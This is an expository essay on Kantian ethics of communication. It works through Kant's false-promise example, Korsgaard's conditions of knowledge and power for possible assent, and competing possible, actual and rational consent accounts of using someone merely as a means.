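# Kantian conditions for respectful communication: what the hearer must know and be able to do

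## Kant's false promise and the terms it introduces

Kantian ethics is a family of moral theories based on the idea that every person has a standing that limits what others may do to them, however useful the result. Philosophers in this tradition apply the idea to speech as well as to force. They hold that speaking to someone can respect or violate that person's agency (roughly, the ability to decide and act for reasons), and that kind intentions and good outcomes do not determine which it does. Much of their writing about lying and pressure goes back to Kant's short example of a false promise.

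In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a man who needs to borrow money and knows he will never be able to repay it. The man also knows that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay by a set date, so he considers making the promise anyway. Kant discusses the case twice. He first asks what would happen if everyone in need made such promises, and answers that nobody would believe them, so both the promise and its purpose would become impossible. The second time, at 4:429–430 in the standard edition, he considers only the interaction between the borrower and the lender. He writes that the borrower wants to use the lender merely as a means, and explains why in two remarks.

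The first remark is that the lender "cannot possibly" go along with the borrower's way of treating him. Translators differ over the verb. Allen Wood uses "be in harmony with", while other English versions use "agree", "assent" or "consent". The argument depends on "cannot". The borrower asked for a loan, but no loan is taking place, so the lender has had no opportunity to say yes or no to what the borrower is really doing. This is true whether or not the lender would have been angry or refused, and he might even have been generous enough to give the money outright.

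Kant's second remark is that the lender does not contain in himself the end of the action. An end is a purpose, and the remark seems to mean that in a fair dealing both parties can hold the purpose that the dealing serves. In *The Right to Lie*, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1986) interprets it to mean that the lender thinks he is contributing to the borrower's temporary possession of the money, when the borrower's purpose is to keep it. In an honest loan, the lender does take on the borrower's purpose, in the modest sense that he means the borrower to have the use of the money for a while. The deceived lender is serving a purpose he doesn't know about. On Korsgaard's reading, it makes no difference whether he would have been content with that purpose, because he never gets the chance to choose it.

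Kant adds that the conflict is easier to see in attacks on people's freedom and property. That puts the lying promise in the same class as assault and theft, although the lender hands over the money himself and nobody has threatened him. Kant does not say whether he means actual, possible or rational agreement, and his readers still disagree about this.

In a footnote, Kant warns against confusing his principle with the rule of not doing to others what you would not want done to yourself. A criminal could use that rule against the judge who sentences him, since the judge would not want to go to prison either. So the test cannot be whether the person affected likes how he is treated. A doctor who gives a patient a diagnosis he hates to hear may be treating him well, and a flatterer is still lying to someone who enjoys the lies.

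### The formula of humanity

The loan case falls under Kant's formula of humanity, which requires people to use humanity, in themselves or in anyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". The formula is one version of his categorical imperative, a command that binds people whatever they want. A shopper follows the formula when she lets the cashier ring up her groceries and does not trick him into undercharging her.

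"Humanity" here means a rational capacity, not kindness or the human species. Wood, in his notes to Kant, glosses it as the capacity to set ends, find means to them and organise them into a whole. A woman exercises it when she decides to learn the cello, rents one and gives up her Saturday mornings to lessons. Pauline Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, emphasises a further part of the capacity, which is acting on principles and setting ends independently of inclination. The woman does this too when she goes to her lesson although she would rather stay in bed. Since the term refers to a capacity, the formula covers any rational being there might be, human or not.

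In the ordinary sense, an end is a purpose someone acts for, such as catching the bus when running down the street. Persons are ends in another sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) describes persons as having value that, unlike the value of a purpose, does not depend on anybody's wanting them. To treat a person as an end is to accept that her standing limits which purposes one may pursue and how, not to try to bring her about.

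A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, and it includes both what they do and why they do it. The borrower's maxim is that when he needs money he will borrow it and promise repayment, knowing that he will never repay. An everyday maxim is "I leave my phone unanswered at dinner so that the people at the table have my attention." Someone who leaves her phone unanswered to avoid her mother behaves the same way but acts on a different maxim. This matters for speech because an honest borrower and a dishonest one can both say "I'll pay you back on Friday," and a reader could not tell from a transcript which of them was speaking.

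The formula does not forbid people to use each other. In an example Kleingeld takes from Kant's lectures, a man uses a mason as a means to get his house built, and the mason uses him as a means to earn money. Each serves the other's purpose under terms that both have accepted. If the man hires the mason without intending to pay, he uses him merely as a means, that is, for his own purposes and in a way that ignores the mason's standing to decide. It is hard to say exactly where using someone as a means becomes using them merely as a means, and many philosophers think nobody can draw that line without absurd results in some cases. But almost everyone agrees that a person who makes a false promise uses the hearer merely as a means.

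Kant also distinguishes between perfect and imperfect duties. In Korsgaard's summary, a perfect duty requires a particular action or omission, while an imperfect duty requires an end and leaves open what, or how much, one should do towards it. When a tourist asks the way to the station, a passer-by has a perfect duty not to send her in the wrong direction. Helping strangers who look lost is an imperfect duty, so he should sometimes do it, but he does nothing wrong if he walks on today because he is late.

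Kant illustrates the formula with four cases. Suicide and the false promise break perfect duties, while neglecting one's talents and refusing to help people in trouble break imperfect ones. As Kleingeld reads the passage, only in the first two does anyone use a person merely as a means. The man who refuses to help his neighbour fails to support the neighbour's ends, but he does not use the neighbour for anything. Wood has argued that the words "merely as a means" add nothing to the formula. Kleingeld replies that Kant would then have had no reason to divide the cases into pairs, because all four people fail to promote humanity. Her reply seems right on the text of the *Groundwork*. It also helps distinguish two complaints a hearer might have against a speaker, since "you tricked me" is a complaint about being used and "you could have told me more" often is not.

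### Lies, deception and coercion

To lie is to state something one believes to be false so that the hearer will believe it. A comedian's tall story is not a lie, because he does not want anyone to believe it. Deception is broader and includes any way of intentionally causing a false belief, such as leaving the hall light on during a holiday so that burglars will think someone is home. Coercion is getting someone to act by force or threat, so that refusing is not a real option. The standard example is a mugger demanding a wallet.

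Korsgaard holds that, under the formula of humanity, deception and coercion are the most fundamental wrongs that people do to one another. But in the later *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant discusses lying as a breach of duty to oneself. His reason, as Wood notes in his edition of Kant, is that the liar uses his own capacity to communicate as a mere means. The loan passage is more informative about what a lie does to the person who hears it, because there the borrower uses the lender.

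### Two kinds of respect

Kantians often express this by saying that the liar fails to respect the hearer, but the word "respect" has two different uses. The philosopher Stephen Darwall's 1977 article "Two Kinds of Respect" begins with a puzzle, which Clara Lingle quotes in *Rethinking Respect*: moral philosophers like to say that all persons are entitled to respect, yet most people also think that a person can deserve respect or fail to deserve it. It is hard to see how both could be true if respect is a single attitude.

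Darwall answers that there are two attitudes. Appraisal respect is a positive assessment of someone, either as a person or as engaged in some pursuit, such as a young surgeon's respect for a very good older one. Recognition respect consists in "giving appropriate consideration or recognition to some feature of its object" when deciding what to do, according to the article's definition, which Roberto Mordacci quotes in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*. Lingle illustrates the difference by comparing respect for someone's character with respect for her decision. Respecting a character requires thinking highly of it. But suppose a man's sister leaves a safe job to open a café, and he thinks the plan is foolish. He can still respect her decision by telling her so once and not ringing her bank behind her back.

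Recognition respect can have many objects, including laws, other people's feelings and dangerous things. Kantians are concerned with recognition respect for persons, which means giving proper weight, in deciding what to do, to the fact that someone is a person. This is the only kind of respect that speakers can owe to every hearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that people differ in how well they behave, so nobody could owe them all the same high appraisal respect, whereas recognition respect for persons does not depend on how they behave. Even if the lender in Kant's story is a miser whom the borrower has every reason to despise, the borrower may not lie to him.

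A person can also have appraisal respect for someone without recognition respect. A swindler may sincerely admire his victim's shrewdness and design the fraud around it, feeding her the sort of evidence that a shrewd person would look for. He has plenty of appraisal respect for her, but no sense that her being a person puts a limit on his plans.

Lingle objects that Darwall's distinction leaves unexplained why both attitudes should count as respect, and she tries to derive recognition respect for persons from a richer account of appraisal respect. Mordacci argues that equal respect rests on an earlier, hierarchical kind of respect. Both dispute which attitude is more basic, but they still hold that people are entitled to some form of respect as equals. A few philosophers reject that idea and reserve moral respect, or dignity, for morally good people. If they were right, a speaker would need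 to assess a hearer's character before knowing whether a lie would wrong him. On the usual reading of Kant, by contrast, persons have a claim to respect whatever their moral record.

### Why speech is a central case

The borrower could have taken the money by picking the lender's pocket, and the lender's thinking would have played no part. By asking, he makes the outcome depend on the lender's thinking it over and deciding to lend it. Most of what people do with words is like this. A warning or a sales pitch usually gets its result only if the hearer understands it, draws a conclusion and acts on it. (There are exceptions, such as a shout that merely startles.) So a speaker who wants something from a hearer normally has to rely on the hearer's capacity to reason and decide, which is the capacity that the formula of humanity protects.

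The lender may reason the same way whether the borrower is honest or dishonest: he needs the money, he will repay me on Friday, and I can spare it until then. The honest borrower gives the lender a premise he believes is true and leaves the rest to him, while the dishonest borrower starts from the result he wants and chooses whatever premise will produce it. Korsgaard compares the dishonest borrower to someone working out which levers to pull on a machine. In her account, physical force treats a person's body as a tool, and lying "treats someone's reason as a tool". This rests on her reading of Kant, in which a person is a first cause, someone who starts things by deciding. The deceiver turns the victim's decision into a link in a causal chain that the deceiver started.

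Korsgaard argues that a hearer takes part in an exchange as an agent only if the hearer knows what is going on and has some power over the proceedings. The victims of a false promise and of a mugging both think and choose, yet the Kantian wants to say that both have been left out. The speaker's desire for a result is not the fault, since an honest borrower may want the money just as badly as a lying one. Falsehood alone doesn't separate respectful from disrespectful speech either, because a mugger may tell the truth about what will happen if the victim keeps the wallet, and the victim may reason correctly from that information.

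## Korsgaard's argument for the two conditions

Kant writes that the lender "cannot possibly" assent to what the borrower is doing, but he never explains what makes assent impossible. Korsgaard supplies an explanation, and the two conditions come out of it. She argues in continuous prose, but with the steps separated the argument looks like this:

1. A person treats someone as a mere means if he acts towards her in a way she cannot possibly assent to.
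2. "Cannot" is literal. It isn't enough that she would refuse, or would dislike what he does. Something has to make assent impossible.
3. Nobody can assent to a way of acting without having a chance to do so.
4. A person has that chance only if she knows what is going on and has "some power over the proceedings".
5. So knowledge and some power are conditions of possible assent.
6. Deception depends on the other person's ignorance, and coercion depends on her powerlessness.
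7. So nobody can assent to being deceived or coerced, and anyone who deceives or coerces a person treats her as a mere means.

The first premise is Korsgaard's reading of Kant, and readers who think Kant meant actual or rational agreement reject it. The later steps would need a defence even if everyone accepted the first.

Korsgaard defends the second premise with the example of a stolen present. A man steals something, say a watch, that its owner was planning to give him. Both want him to have it, and she may be too fond of him, or too indifferent, to be annoyed. If "cannot assent" only meant "would be annoyed", he would not have wronged her. Korsgaard thinks he has plainly used her as a mere means, and that seems right. She wanted him to have the watch, but she never gave it to him, because he took it first.

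The argument depends mainly on the third and fourth premises. The lender in Kant's story has no chance to assent because he doesn't know what the borrower is really doing. A mugger's victim, by contrast, understands exactly what the mugger wants but has no say in whether he gets it. In *What's Wrong With Lying?*, a plainer essay on the same subject, Korsgaard describes the two conditions as power over one's own actions and knowledge of what is going on. She calls them the conditions under which a person can decide for herself.

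### The test, and a lender who isn't fooled

Korsgaard turns the conditions into a test that a person can apply to his own plans. He imagines that the other person knows what he is trying to do and has the power to stop him. If what he is trying to do then "cannot be what is really happening", the action is by its nature one that the other person cannot assent to. In Korsgaard's shorter version, an action fails if it depends "for its nature and efficacy on the other's ignorance or powerlessness".

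Someone who asks a neighbour for the loan of a ladder passes easily. The neighbour knows what he wants and can refuse, and he is still asking to borrow a ladder. A bag-snatcher fails. If the owner of the bag could easily hold on to it and lets go instead, he has not wrested it from her, because in a sense she is freely giving it to him. (Korsgaard adds that she does not mean this as a legal point.)

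The hard case for the argument is a lender who happens to know that the borrower's promise is false, but hands over the money because he wants the borrower to have it. He has knowledge, power and goodwill, and he seems to have assented to a false promise.

Korsgaard answers that a lender who knows the promise is false hasn't accepted it, even if he hands over the money. If he says "never mind that nonsense, just take this money", he is brushing the promise aside and giving a handout, which is a different transaction. If he hands over the money without saying anything, he is only pretending to accept the promise. Someone who really accepts a promise of repayment on Friday expects the money on Friday, and this lender does not expect it. Kahn (2014), in *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks*, argues that the lender can consent to giving the money but not to the deceit,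 because if the two of them arrange for him to consent to it, it is no longer deceit.

Some critics reply that a person could agree beforehand to being lied to. Korsgaard answers in a footnote that people who seem to do this have usually agreed to something else. A patient may tell her doctor not to let her know if she is fatally ill, even if she asks. She has agreed to remain uninformed, and if she does ask, she cannot be certain that the answer is true. If she agreed to lies in general, Korsgaard doubts that she would go on trusting the doctor. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a patient who made the agreement years ago may well believe a cheerful answer today, and then the lie works although she once authorised it. Korsgaard can still say that the patient agreed to a policy. When the doctor speaks, the patient doesn't know that this is one of the lies, so she has no chance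 to accept or refuse it.

### A wrong, or only a description?

The test may only reflect what the word "deceive" means. Nobody can knowingly be deceived, just as nobody can be surprised by something she fully expects, and it isn't obvious that anything moral follows. Kahn, who defends Korsgaard, admits that the approach relies on an analysis of how deceit, force and coercion each rule out consent, and that its supporters haven't provided one. He suspects that this is because the analysis is hard to give.

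In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, a man planning a surprise party for his wife lies to his sister-in-law about where he will be that afternoon, because she could never keep the secret. He couldn't be deceiving her if she knew what he was doing, so he fails the test just as the borrower does, although many people would say he has done nothing wrong. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill, who reached conclusions close to Korsgaard's in 1985, avoids this result by applying the requirement only to a person's fundamental principles, and the host's might be one of friendship. Kahn concedes that this can look sophistical, since one ends up asking when a deception really counts as a deception. Korsgaard holds that every deception fails the test and treats exceptions as a separate problem.

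Her word "efficacy" keeps the test from being a truism. A passenger who hums on the bus without the driver's knowledge is doing something that, under that description, the driver cannot know about. But if the driver noticed, the passenger could go on humming and enjoy it just as much. The borrower needs the lender's ignorance because he expects to get no money without it. So a good first question to ask of a plan is whether it would still work if the other person knew about it.

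However, the lender who isn't fooled is a problem for this question as well. The borrower gets the money even though the lender knows everything, so if the test were about results, the borrower would pass. He fails only because he set out to get the money by deceit, and that isn't how he got it. The verdict therefore has to be about the borrower's maxim, whatever the lender knows.

In a later paper that is critical of consent readings in general, *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, Kahn distinguishes agent-centred accounts, which look at the maxim of the person acting, from patient-centred accounts, which look at the condition of the person affected. He illustrates the difference with the philosopher Samuel Kerstein's example of a man who hails a cab and asks for the airport, not knowing that someone has hypnotised the driver into believing he cannot refuse any request. The driver cannot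 say no, yet the passenger does not seem to be using him as a mere means. Kahn classes Korsgaard's account as agent-centred, so the example does not count against her.

That is the better reading of her test, but it means that the test applies to what the speaker is trying to do, while the two conditions concern whether the hearer has knowledge and power. The test and the conditions usually give the same result, but the lender who isn't fooled satisfies both conditions even though the borrower fails the test, and the hypnotised driver lacks power even though his passenger passes the test.

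Something similar can happen with threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a salesman who wants a list of sales leads from his office manager. He threatens to tell their colleagues that she is a lesbian, unaware that nearly everyone knows already and that company policy entitles him to the list. She takes the threat for an ill-judged joke and gives him the leads. Because she agreed voluntarily, some philosophers conclude that he has only revealed a bad attitude. On Korsgaard's test he has done more, because he tried to extort the list, and it isn't extortion if the other person is free to refuse and hands it over willingly.

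### Necessary, sufficient, and how much power

The difference between the conditions and the test also bears on whether the conditions are necessary. Suppose a jogger collapses and a passer-by gives him CPR. The jogger doesn't know what is happening and cannot stop it. If respectful treatment always required such knowledge and power, the passer-by would be wronging him. Critics have used this case against O'Neill's formulation, which says that we use others as mere means when they cannot consent to our use of them.

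One suggested fix is to blame an agent only if she herself made the other person unable to consent. That clears the passer-by, but it also clears a man who sexually assaults someone a stranger has drugged. Korsgaard's test gives the right answer in both cases. The passer-by would still be giving the jogger first aid if he came round and could push her away, so her action doesn't depend on his helplessness, whereas the assault depends on the victim's helplessness, whoever caused it. The same reasoning covers a nurse who talks soothingly to a delirious patient, provided she says nothing that he would accept only because he is confused.

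So knowledge and power are necessary for assent. A speaker may sometimes act rightly towards someone who cannot assent at all, but he may not rely on the hearer's lack of knowledge or power.

There are good reasons to doubt that the two conditions are also sufficient for respectful treatment. Suppose a rich man offers to pay for the education of a poor woman's children if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the terms. He threatens nothing, and if she declines she is no worse off than before. His offer passes Korsgaard's test, because he could make the same offer to a woman who knew all about it and was free to turn it down. Many people still think he would be treating her as a mere means. A defender of the test could say that poverty has deprived her of power, but then "power" would have to include much more than the ability to stop what someone is doing. It is simpler to admit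 that people can be used badly even when both conditions are met.

Kahn's later paper adds the case of a servile person who knows how someone is using him and could object, but consents because he thinks he deserves no better. A speaker can also wrong someone without using him, for instance by showing contempt for him.

Korsgaard's argument needs only the claim that without knowledge and power "the concept of assent does not apply", so none of this refutes it. But her list of conditions is incomplete by her own account, though her later essay might suggest otherwise. In that essay she says the usual ban on lying to people for their own good doesn't protect those whose reason has been severely impaired, for example by insanity or drunkenness. A very drunk man may know that his friend is offering him fifty dollars for his car, and be able to say no. If his yes still doesn't count, that is because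 he is in no state to think about the offer. The capacity to reason is a third condition, which Korsgaard takes for granted in ordinary adults.

A different problem is how much power "some power over the proceedings" requires. Japa Pallikkathayil, a critic of the possible-consent reading, takes that reading to demand only that the other person be able to signal yes or no. As Kahn explains her objection, a murderer could meet that demand by asking his victim whether he may shoot her and then ignoring her answer. Kahn replies that O'Neill explicitly rejects such a weak reading, since someone who continues despite a refusal has left no real possibility of refusing. Korsgaard's wording also rules it out, because her test mentions the power "to stop you", which the murderer's victim lacks.

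Pallikkathayil also worries that the requirement demands too much. Someone looks out of her window to see whether people in the street are wearing coats, and a passer-by signals to her to stop. If he had a veto over every use anyone made of him, she would have to draw the curtains. Kahn thinks that at most she would have to stop looking at that man. Korsgaard's test may not require even this, since checking the weather doesn't depend on his being unable to prevent it. But if she keeps staring at him because he can't do anything about it, she fails the test. Here too, the result depends on how one describes what she is doing.

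"Some" therefore requires only that the hearer can stop this speaker from doing this particular thing. The hearer needn't be the speaker's equal in money or rank. But Korgaard doesn't say how much a hearer can stand to lose by refusing before the power to refuse stops being real, so the word doesn't settle the case of a tenant who can say no to her landlord only by losing her flat.

### The argument from shared ends

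Korsgaard's second argument starts from Kant's remark that the lender does not contain the end of the action in himself. The borrower hides his real end, which prevents the lender from choosing whether to contribute to it.

Korsgaard compares the false promise to stealing someone's voter registration card and voting in her place. The thief might explain that he voted for the candidate she would have chosen anyway. The victim may be somewhat less upset when she hears this, and the election result is the same, but he has still wronged her. The false promise is wrong for the same reason, even if the lender had been about to offer the money.

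Korsgaard then makes a stronger claim, that the end of a deceptive action cannot be good. She relies on Kant's view that what we call good must be something every reasonable person could desire. If other people are in no position to choose an end, she argues, it cannot be good as the end of that action. So everyone who is to contribute to a joint project must be in a position to decide whether to contribute. On this view, if a fundraiser collected for a donkey sanctuary and secretly spent the money on a children's hospital, funding the hospital would not be good as the end of his action, although the hospital is a fine thing to pay for.

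This step is weaker than the rest. Even if a good end is one that every reasonable person could want, it doesn't follow that everyone who helped bring it about must have had a chance to choose it. The donors to the sanctuary could all want a children's hospital even though they had no chance to choose it. The fundraiser has clearly wronged them, but the voting comparison explains why without any claim about what makes ends good.

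The argument from ends also covers more cases than the argument from assent. In another of the Encyclopedia's examples, some young men hiking in the Rocky Mountains are without water in the late afternoon and unsure of the way down. They see a hiker who parked near them that morning and follow him down. They are embarrassed to need his help, so they take care that he doesn't notice. By staying out of sight, they prevent him from choosing whether to help them get down safely. The argument from ends therefore seems to imply that they are treating him as a mere means, which is hard to believe.

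The argument from assent handles this case better. If the hiker turned round and saw the people following him, and could shake them off but didn't bother, they would still be following him down the mountain, though they would not have spared themselves embarrassment. The philosopher Lina Papadaki would amend the argument from ends so that it applies only where the person has a right to make the choice. That probably gives the right answer about the hiker, but we would then have to work out what rights people have before we could tell who is treating whom as a mere means.

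The problem is smaller for speech. The young men never say anything to the hiker, but the borrower asks the lender for something. Korsgaard holds that respect for autonomy affects our treatment of others most directly when we enlist their help, and someone who asks for help has already asked the other person to make a choice. If the borrower then conceals what the choice is about, the lender has a complaint that the hiker lacks.

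### Reason as a tool

Korsgaard's image of the deceiver pulling levers on a machine depends on her contrast between a tool and a person, who is a first cause. A tool, she writes, has two essential characteristics: it is there for someone to use, and it doesn't control itself. The false promiser expects that promising repayment next week will lead the lender to choose to hand over the money, and he treats that choice as one more event to bring about.

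Korsgaard says that the wrong lies in preventing or diverting a person's decision. This covers the deceived lender, even though he thinks the matter over and makes a decision himself. He decides to make a loan, but he is in fact giving his money away, which he never decided to do.

A harder objection is that honest people predict each other too. An honest borrower may expect his friend to say yes if he names a date for repayment, and he may wait until after her lunch to ask. If prediction were the fault, hardly anyone could ask for anything. In her later essay, Korsgaard identifies the fault more exactly when she writes that the liar, in deciding what to say, thinks "only about what levers to pull". The honest borrower also hopes and guesses, but he accepts that the decision is his friend's, and he won't say something false to get the money.

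Korsgaard suggests in a footnote that lying may violate autonomy more deeply than force does. A robber ignores his victim's ability to reason, while a liar uses it, since a lie would have no effect on a creature that didn't draw conclusions. But force carries a risk of injury that lying does not. *Why deception is worse than coercion* (Mahon 2024) defends the ranking in its title, assuming that both do equal harm.

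Korsgaard's argument needs deception and coercion to be different wrongs, and Mahon defends this claim too. Some writers treat lying as a form of coercion. Mahon quotes one of them, Lars Svendsen, who reasons that knowledge gives power, so a liar deprives his victim of power. If Svendsen were right, the condition about power would be enough, since it would include the condition about knowledge. Mahon replies that deception and coercion work differently, and he points to Korsgaard's choice of verbs. In her wording, force makes a person contribute to an end, while lies trick her into it.

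The remedies for coercion and deception also differ. Telling a mugging victim the whole truth about the mugger doesn't free her, and assuring the lender that he is free to refuse doesn't inform him. A confident swindler may well give that assurance. Because a hearer can meet either condition without the other, it makes sense to keep both.

### Where the speaker's responsibility ends

If each person starts events by making decisions, each is partly responsible for what happens. Korsgaard concludes that a speaker who appeals straightforwardly to another person's reason is responsible for his own part, and the hearer is responsible for what she does next. A liar tries to make the hearer's decision as well as his own. Korsgaard argues that because he has taken over that decision, he is responsible for the results, good or bad, at least in his own conscience.

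Korsgaard's account explains a verdict of Kant's that most people would find harsh. A servant, following instructions, tells a visitor that his master is not at home. The master slips out and commits a crime, which the watchman sent to arrest him would otherwise have prevented. Kant holds the servant partly to blame, though the servant had no idea what his master was about to do. She argues that the servant is answerable because he took it on himself to determine what the visitor would do next. She concludes that the liar bears the risk of doing this, but not that nobody should ever take it.

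Korsgaard's example of honesty is a true story she heard from a physician. A colleague of his had told a patient that he had a terrible illness and would probably die, and the patient went home and killed himself. The colleague felt she had been "burned" and resolved not to tell patients such things in future. Korsgaard thinks the colleague drew the wrong lesson, because the patient may have had what he considered good reasons and the decision was his to make. She allows that the news may have left him unable to make a competent decision, but objects that the colleague seems to have had no evidence of this apart from disagreeing with what he did.

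The boundary plausibly settles whose decision it was, but an honest speaker may still have other things to answer for. The physician could have told the truth brutally, or sent the patient home with nobody to talk to, and either would have been her own failing.

In *Norms of Truthfulness and Non-Deception in Kantian Ethics*, Wilson raises a related objection. He argues that accounts like Korsgaard's focus so closely on deliberate interference that they miss carelessness. Suppose someone on her way to a job interview asks a stranger for directions. If he sends her the wrong way because he wants the job himself, he fails Korsgaard's test. If he does so because he can't be bothered to think, she is just as lost, but he has no plan that depends on her ignorance. Wilson would count both as failures to respect her capacity to run her own life, though he agrees that deliberate manipulation is worse.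 Korsgaard could reply that a thoughtless answer isn't a straightforward appeal to anyone's reason. If so, the stranger would be responsible for her missing the interview, but this would not show that he had used her.

Wilson also objects that this kind of account treats selfish lies and lies told for the hearer's good as equally wrong, because both are deceptive in form. Korsgaard in fact holds that lies told for the hearer's good are "in a way worse than others", because the liar takes over a decision about the hearer's life that the hearer has a special right to make.

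## Which kind of consent matters: possible, actual or rational

Korsgaard's two conditions rest on her view that the lender has no chance to agree to what the borrower is doing. Other readers of Kant think the problem is that the lender hasn't in fact agreed, or that he would have no good reason to. The three readings lead to different conclusions about ordinary exchanges. Suppose a nurse asks a colleague to take her Saturday shift. He is free to refuse and does, although he has no plans for Saturday and owes her a favour. He could have agreed and had reason to, but he didn't.

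Actual consent is agreement that someone really gives, whether express, such as a spoken yes, or tacit. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes tacit consent as a choice made by acting or keeping silent, in a clear situation and without coercion. Rational consent is the hypothetical agreement that a person would have good reason to give, whether or not anyone asks her. Possible consent requires only that she be in a position to agree or refuse.

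The main accounts of using someone merely as a means differ over which kind of consent matters, and over what the person has to be consenting to:

- Possible consent to the action (Korsgaard): one uses a person merely as a means if and only if the nature of one's action makes it impossible for her to consent to it.
- Possible consent to the maxim (Onora O'Neill and Thomas Hill): one uses a person merely as a means if and only if she cannot consent to one's maxim.
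- Possible rational consent (Derek Parfit): one uses a person merely as a means if and only if one uses her in a way to which she could not rationally consent.
- Bare actual consent: one uses a person merely as a means if and only if one uses her without her actual consent to that use.

Kleingeld states the four criteria in roughly this way before rejecting them all in favour of her own. Her wording makes each a complete definition, which its defenders did not always intend. Fahmy (2022), in *Never Merely as a Means*, points out that O'Neill claims only to identify cases where someone is certainly using another person merely as a means, and leaves open whether there are others.

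### O'Neill's case for possible consent

O'Neill opens *Between consenting adults* (1990), a reprint of her 1985 article, by observing that few moral criticisms are more serious than the charge of having used someone, although people agree little on what the charge means. According to a blog summary of the article, *Between Consenting Adults* (2006), she rejects three popular ideas about how to avoid using someone.

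O'Neill argues that treating people as persons is not a matter of tone and manner. An impersonal exchange with a salesperson can be perfectly acceptable, and a charming seducer may be using the person he charms. A hearer therefore learns very little from a speaker's warmth about whether he is respecting her.

She also rejects actual consent because consent is opaque, meaning that a person who agrees to a plan under one description may not have agreed to it under another. Suppose a man agrees to answer a few questions about his kitchen, thinking the caller is doing a survey, when the caller wants to find out whether he can afford a new kitchen. The man consented to answering questions, but not to the part of the plan he would have cared about.

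O'Neill objects that relying on hypothetical consent may lead to coercing people in the name of their more rational selves, a danger Isaiah Berlin had described in political thought. A man who is sure that any rational person would want to stop smoking could hide his wife's cigarettes and say she had, in the relevant sense, agreed. O'Neill adds that the idea is incomplete, since it doesn't say which aspects of a plan the rational self has to approve. The more general objection behind both is that if what mattered were what people want, or would want if they thought more clearly, asking them would only be a way of finding that out.

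O'Neill instead requires that consent be possible, and she holds that it is possible only where refusal is also possible. The people closely involved in a proposal must be able to "avert or modify the action" by withholding their consent. They must be able to consent to the speaker's underlying maxim. In a passage quoted by Kahn, she explains that a deceiver hides this maxim and reveals lesser intentions that misleadingly suggest an innocent one. A coercive maxim can be "brutally plain", but the victim cannot choose between consenting and refusing. Korsgaard's conditions about knowledge and power are meant to cover these cases, so for lies and threats the difference between consenting to an action and consenting to a maxim hardly matters.

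Her objection to actual consent is less decisive than it looks. Kleingeld replies that consent produced by deceit or manipulation isn't genuine, and that we can require genuine consent. The man with the kitchen never consented to a sales call, so an actual-consent criterion with this requirement gives the right answer about him.

### Kleingeld's objections to the rival accounts

Kleingeld argues that Korsgaard's criterion covers too few cases. If a surgeon kills a healthy man and uses his organs to save five patients, Kleingeld says, nothing about this action makes it impossible for the man to consent. If he were a radical altruist and did consent, the surgeon would still be using his organs to save five people. So Korsgaard would have to say that the surgeon does not use him merely as a means, even if he never agreed. This cannot be Kant's view, because Kant condemned even taking out a tooth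 to transplant it into someone else's mouth.

The objection depends on how we describe the surgeon's action. A donor could consent to "using his organs to save five people", but not to the surgeon's taking them by force, just as the owner of a bag cannot consent to having it snatched. Korsgaard would surely choose the description that mentions force. In a passage quoted in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, she counts forceful actions among those that give their victims "no opportunity to consent". But she then needs a rule for choosing descriptions, and the natural rule is to ask whether the surgeon would have stopped if the man had refused. That brings her close to the account Kleingeld defends.

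Kleingeld thinks that O'Neill and Hill's criterion, on which people are used merely as means if they cannot agree to the agent's maxim, covers too much. A man whose maxim is never to help anyone lets a woman drown while she cries out to him. Because she wants help, she cannot agree to his maxim, so the criterion implies that he is using her merely as a means, even though he isn't using her for anything. O'Neill partly answers this when she writes that "merely not to be used is not enough" for being treated as a person. She could say that the man fails the woman by ignoring her ends rather than by using her, but she would then have to narrow the criterion that Kleingeld attributes to her.

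Parfit thinks that a person can rationally consent to something if she has sufficient reason to allow it, and he counts benefits to other people among her reasons. He imagines a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. The heavy man could rationally consent to dying because his death would save the five. This reading has the strange result that someone who pushed him without asking would not be using him merely as a means. Parfit concludes that we should reject Kant's principle, but Kleingeld replies that Parfit has the wrong principle, because Kant never argues that we may kill, steal or make false promises whenever the victim could rationally agree.

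Another rational reading is based more closely on the victim's own plans. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the lender cannot share the borrower's end because doing so would be irrational for him. He needs the money for his rent, and anyone who wills an end must also will the necessary means within his power or give up the end. This explains the ordinary case well. But a lender with plenty of money and no plans for it could share the borrower's end without irrationality, and the borrower would still have lied to him.

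Kleingeld objects to the bare actual-consent criterion with a case in which consent seems irrelevant. A genocidal dictator subjects people from the group she is exterminating to dangerous medical experiments. One of them, a convinced utilitarian, genuinely consents because he believes that the knowledge gained will outweigh his agony. The dictator had assumed that none of her victims would agree, and she laughs with contempt when she hears that one has. It would be odd to say that she uses everyone except him merely as a means, since she chose them all for the same purpose and would have used him without his consent.

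### Consent as a condition of acting

Kleingeld infers that we have to look at the place of consent in the agent's reasoning. Her definition has three parts. An agent uses another person merely as a means if and only if

1. she uses that person as a means to her own ends, and
2. she does not, as a matter of moral principle, make this use conditional on the person's consent, where
3. "consent" means genuine, actual consent to this particular use for this end.

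The words "as a matter of moral principle" exclude agents who require consent for non-moral reasons, as well as those who are indifferent to it. Suppose the dictator decides to take only volunteers because she finds that funny. She now acts only with consent, but if her mood changed, she would choose the people who protested most loudly. Kleingeld says she still uses all the volunteers merely as means.

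The third part requires the person to be competent and to understand what the agent wants from him and why. He must consent to this, not just approve of the agent's maxim. For example, an applicant may wholeheartedly approve of an employer's maxim of offering fair terms to everyone she hires, but if he prefers a job elsewhere, she can't put him to work.

As evidence that this was Kant's view, Kleingeld notes that Kant first says the lender does not contain the borrower's end, and only then explains that the lender cannot. She takes the impossibility to explain why actual consent is missing. That is a fair reading, but Korsgaard could answer that this explanation is Kant's account of what is wrong with the promise. Kleingeld has better evidence in a student's transcript of the lectures on natural law that Kant gave while writing the *Groundwork*. There he says that a servant with whom one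 makes a contract "must also will it".

The table shows whether, on each account, the agent uses the other person merely as a means. Some entries extend Kleingeld's reasoning to cases she does not discuss.

| Account | False promise | Taking organs without consent | Dictator and consenting victim | Leaving someone to drown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
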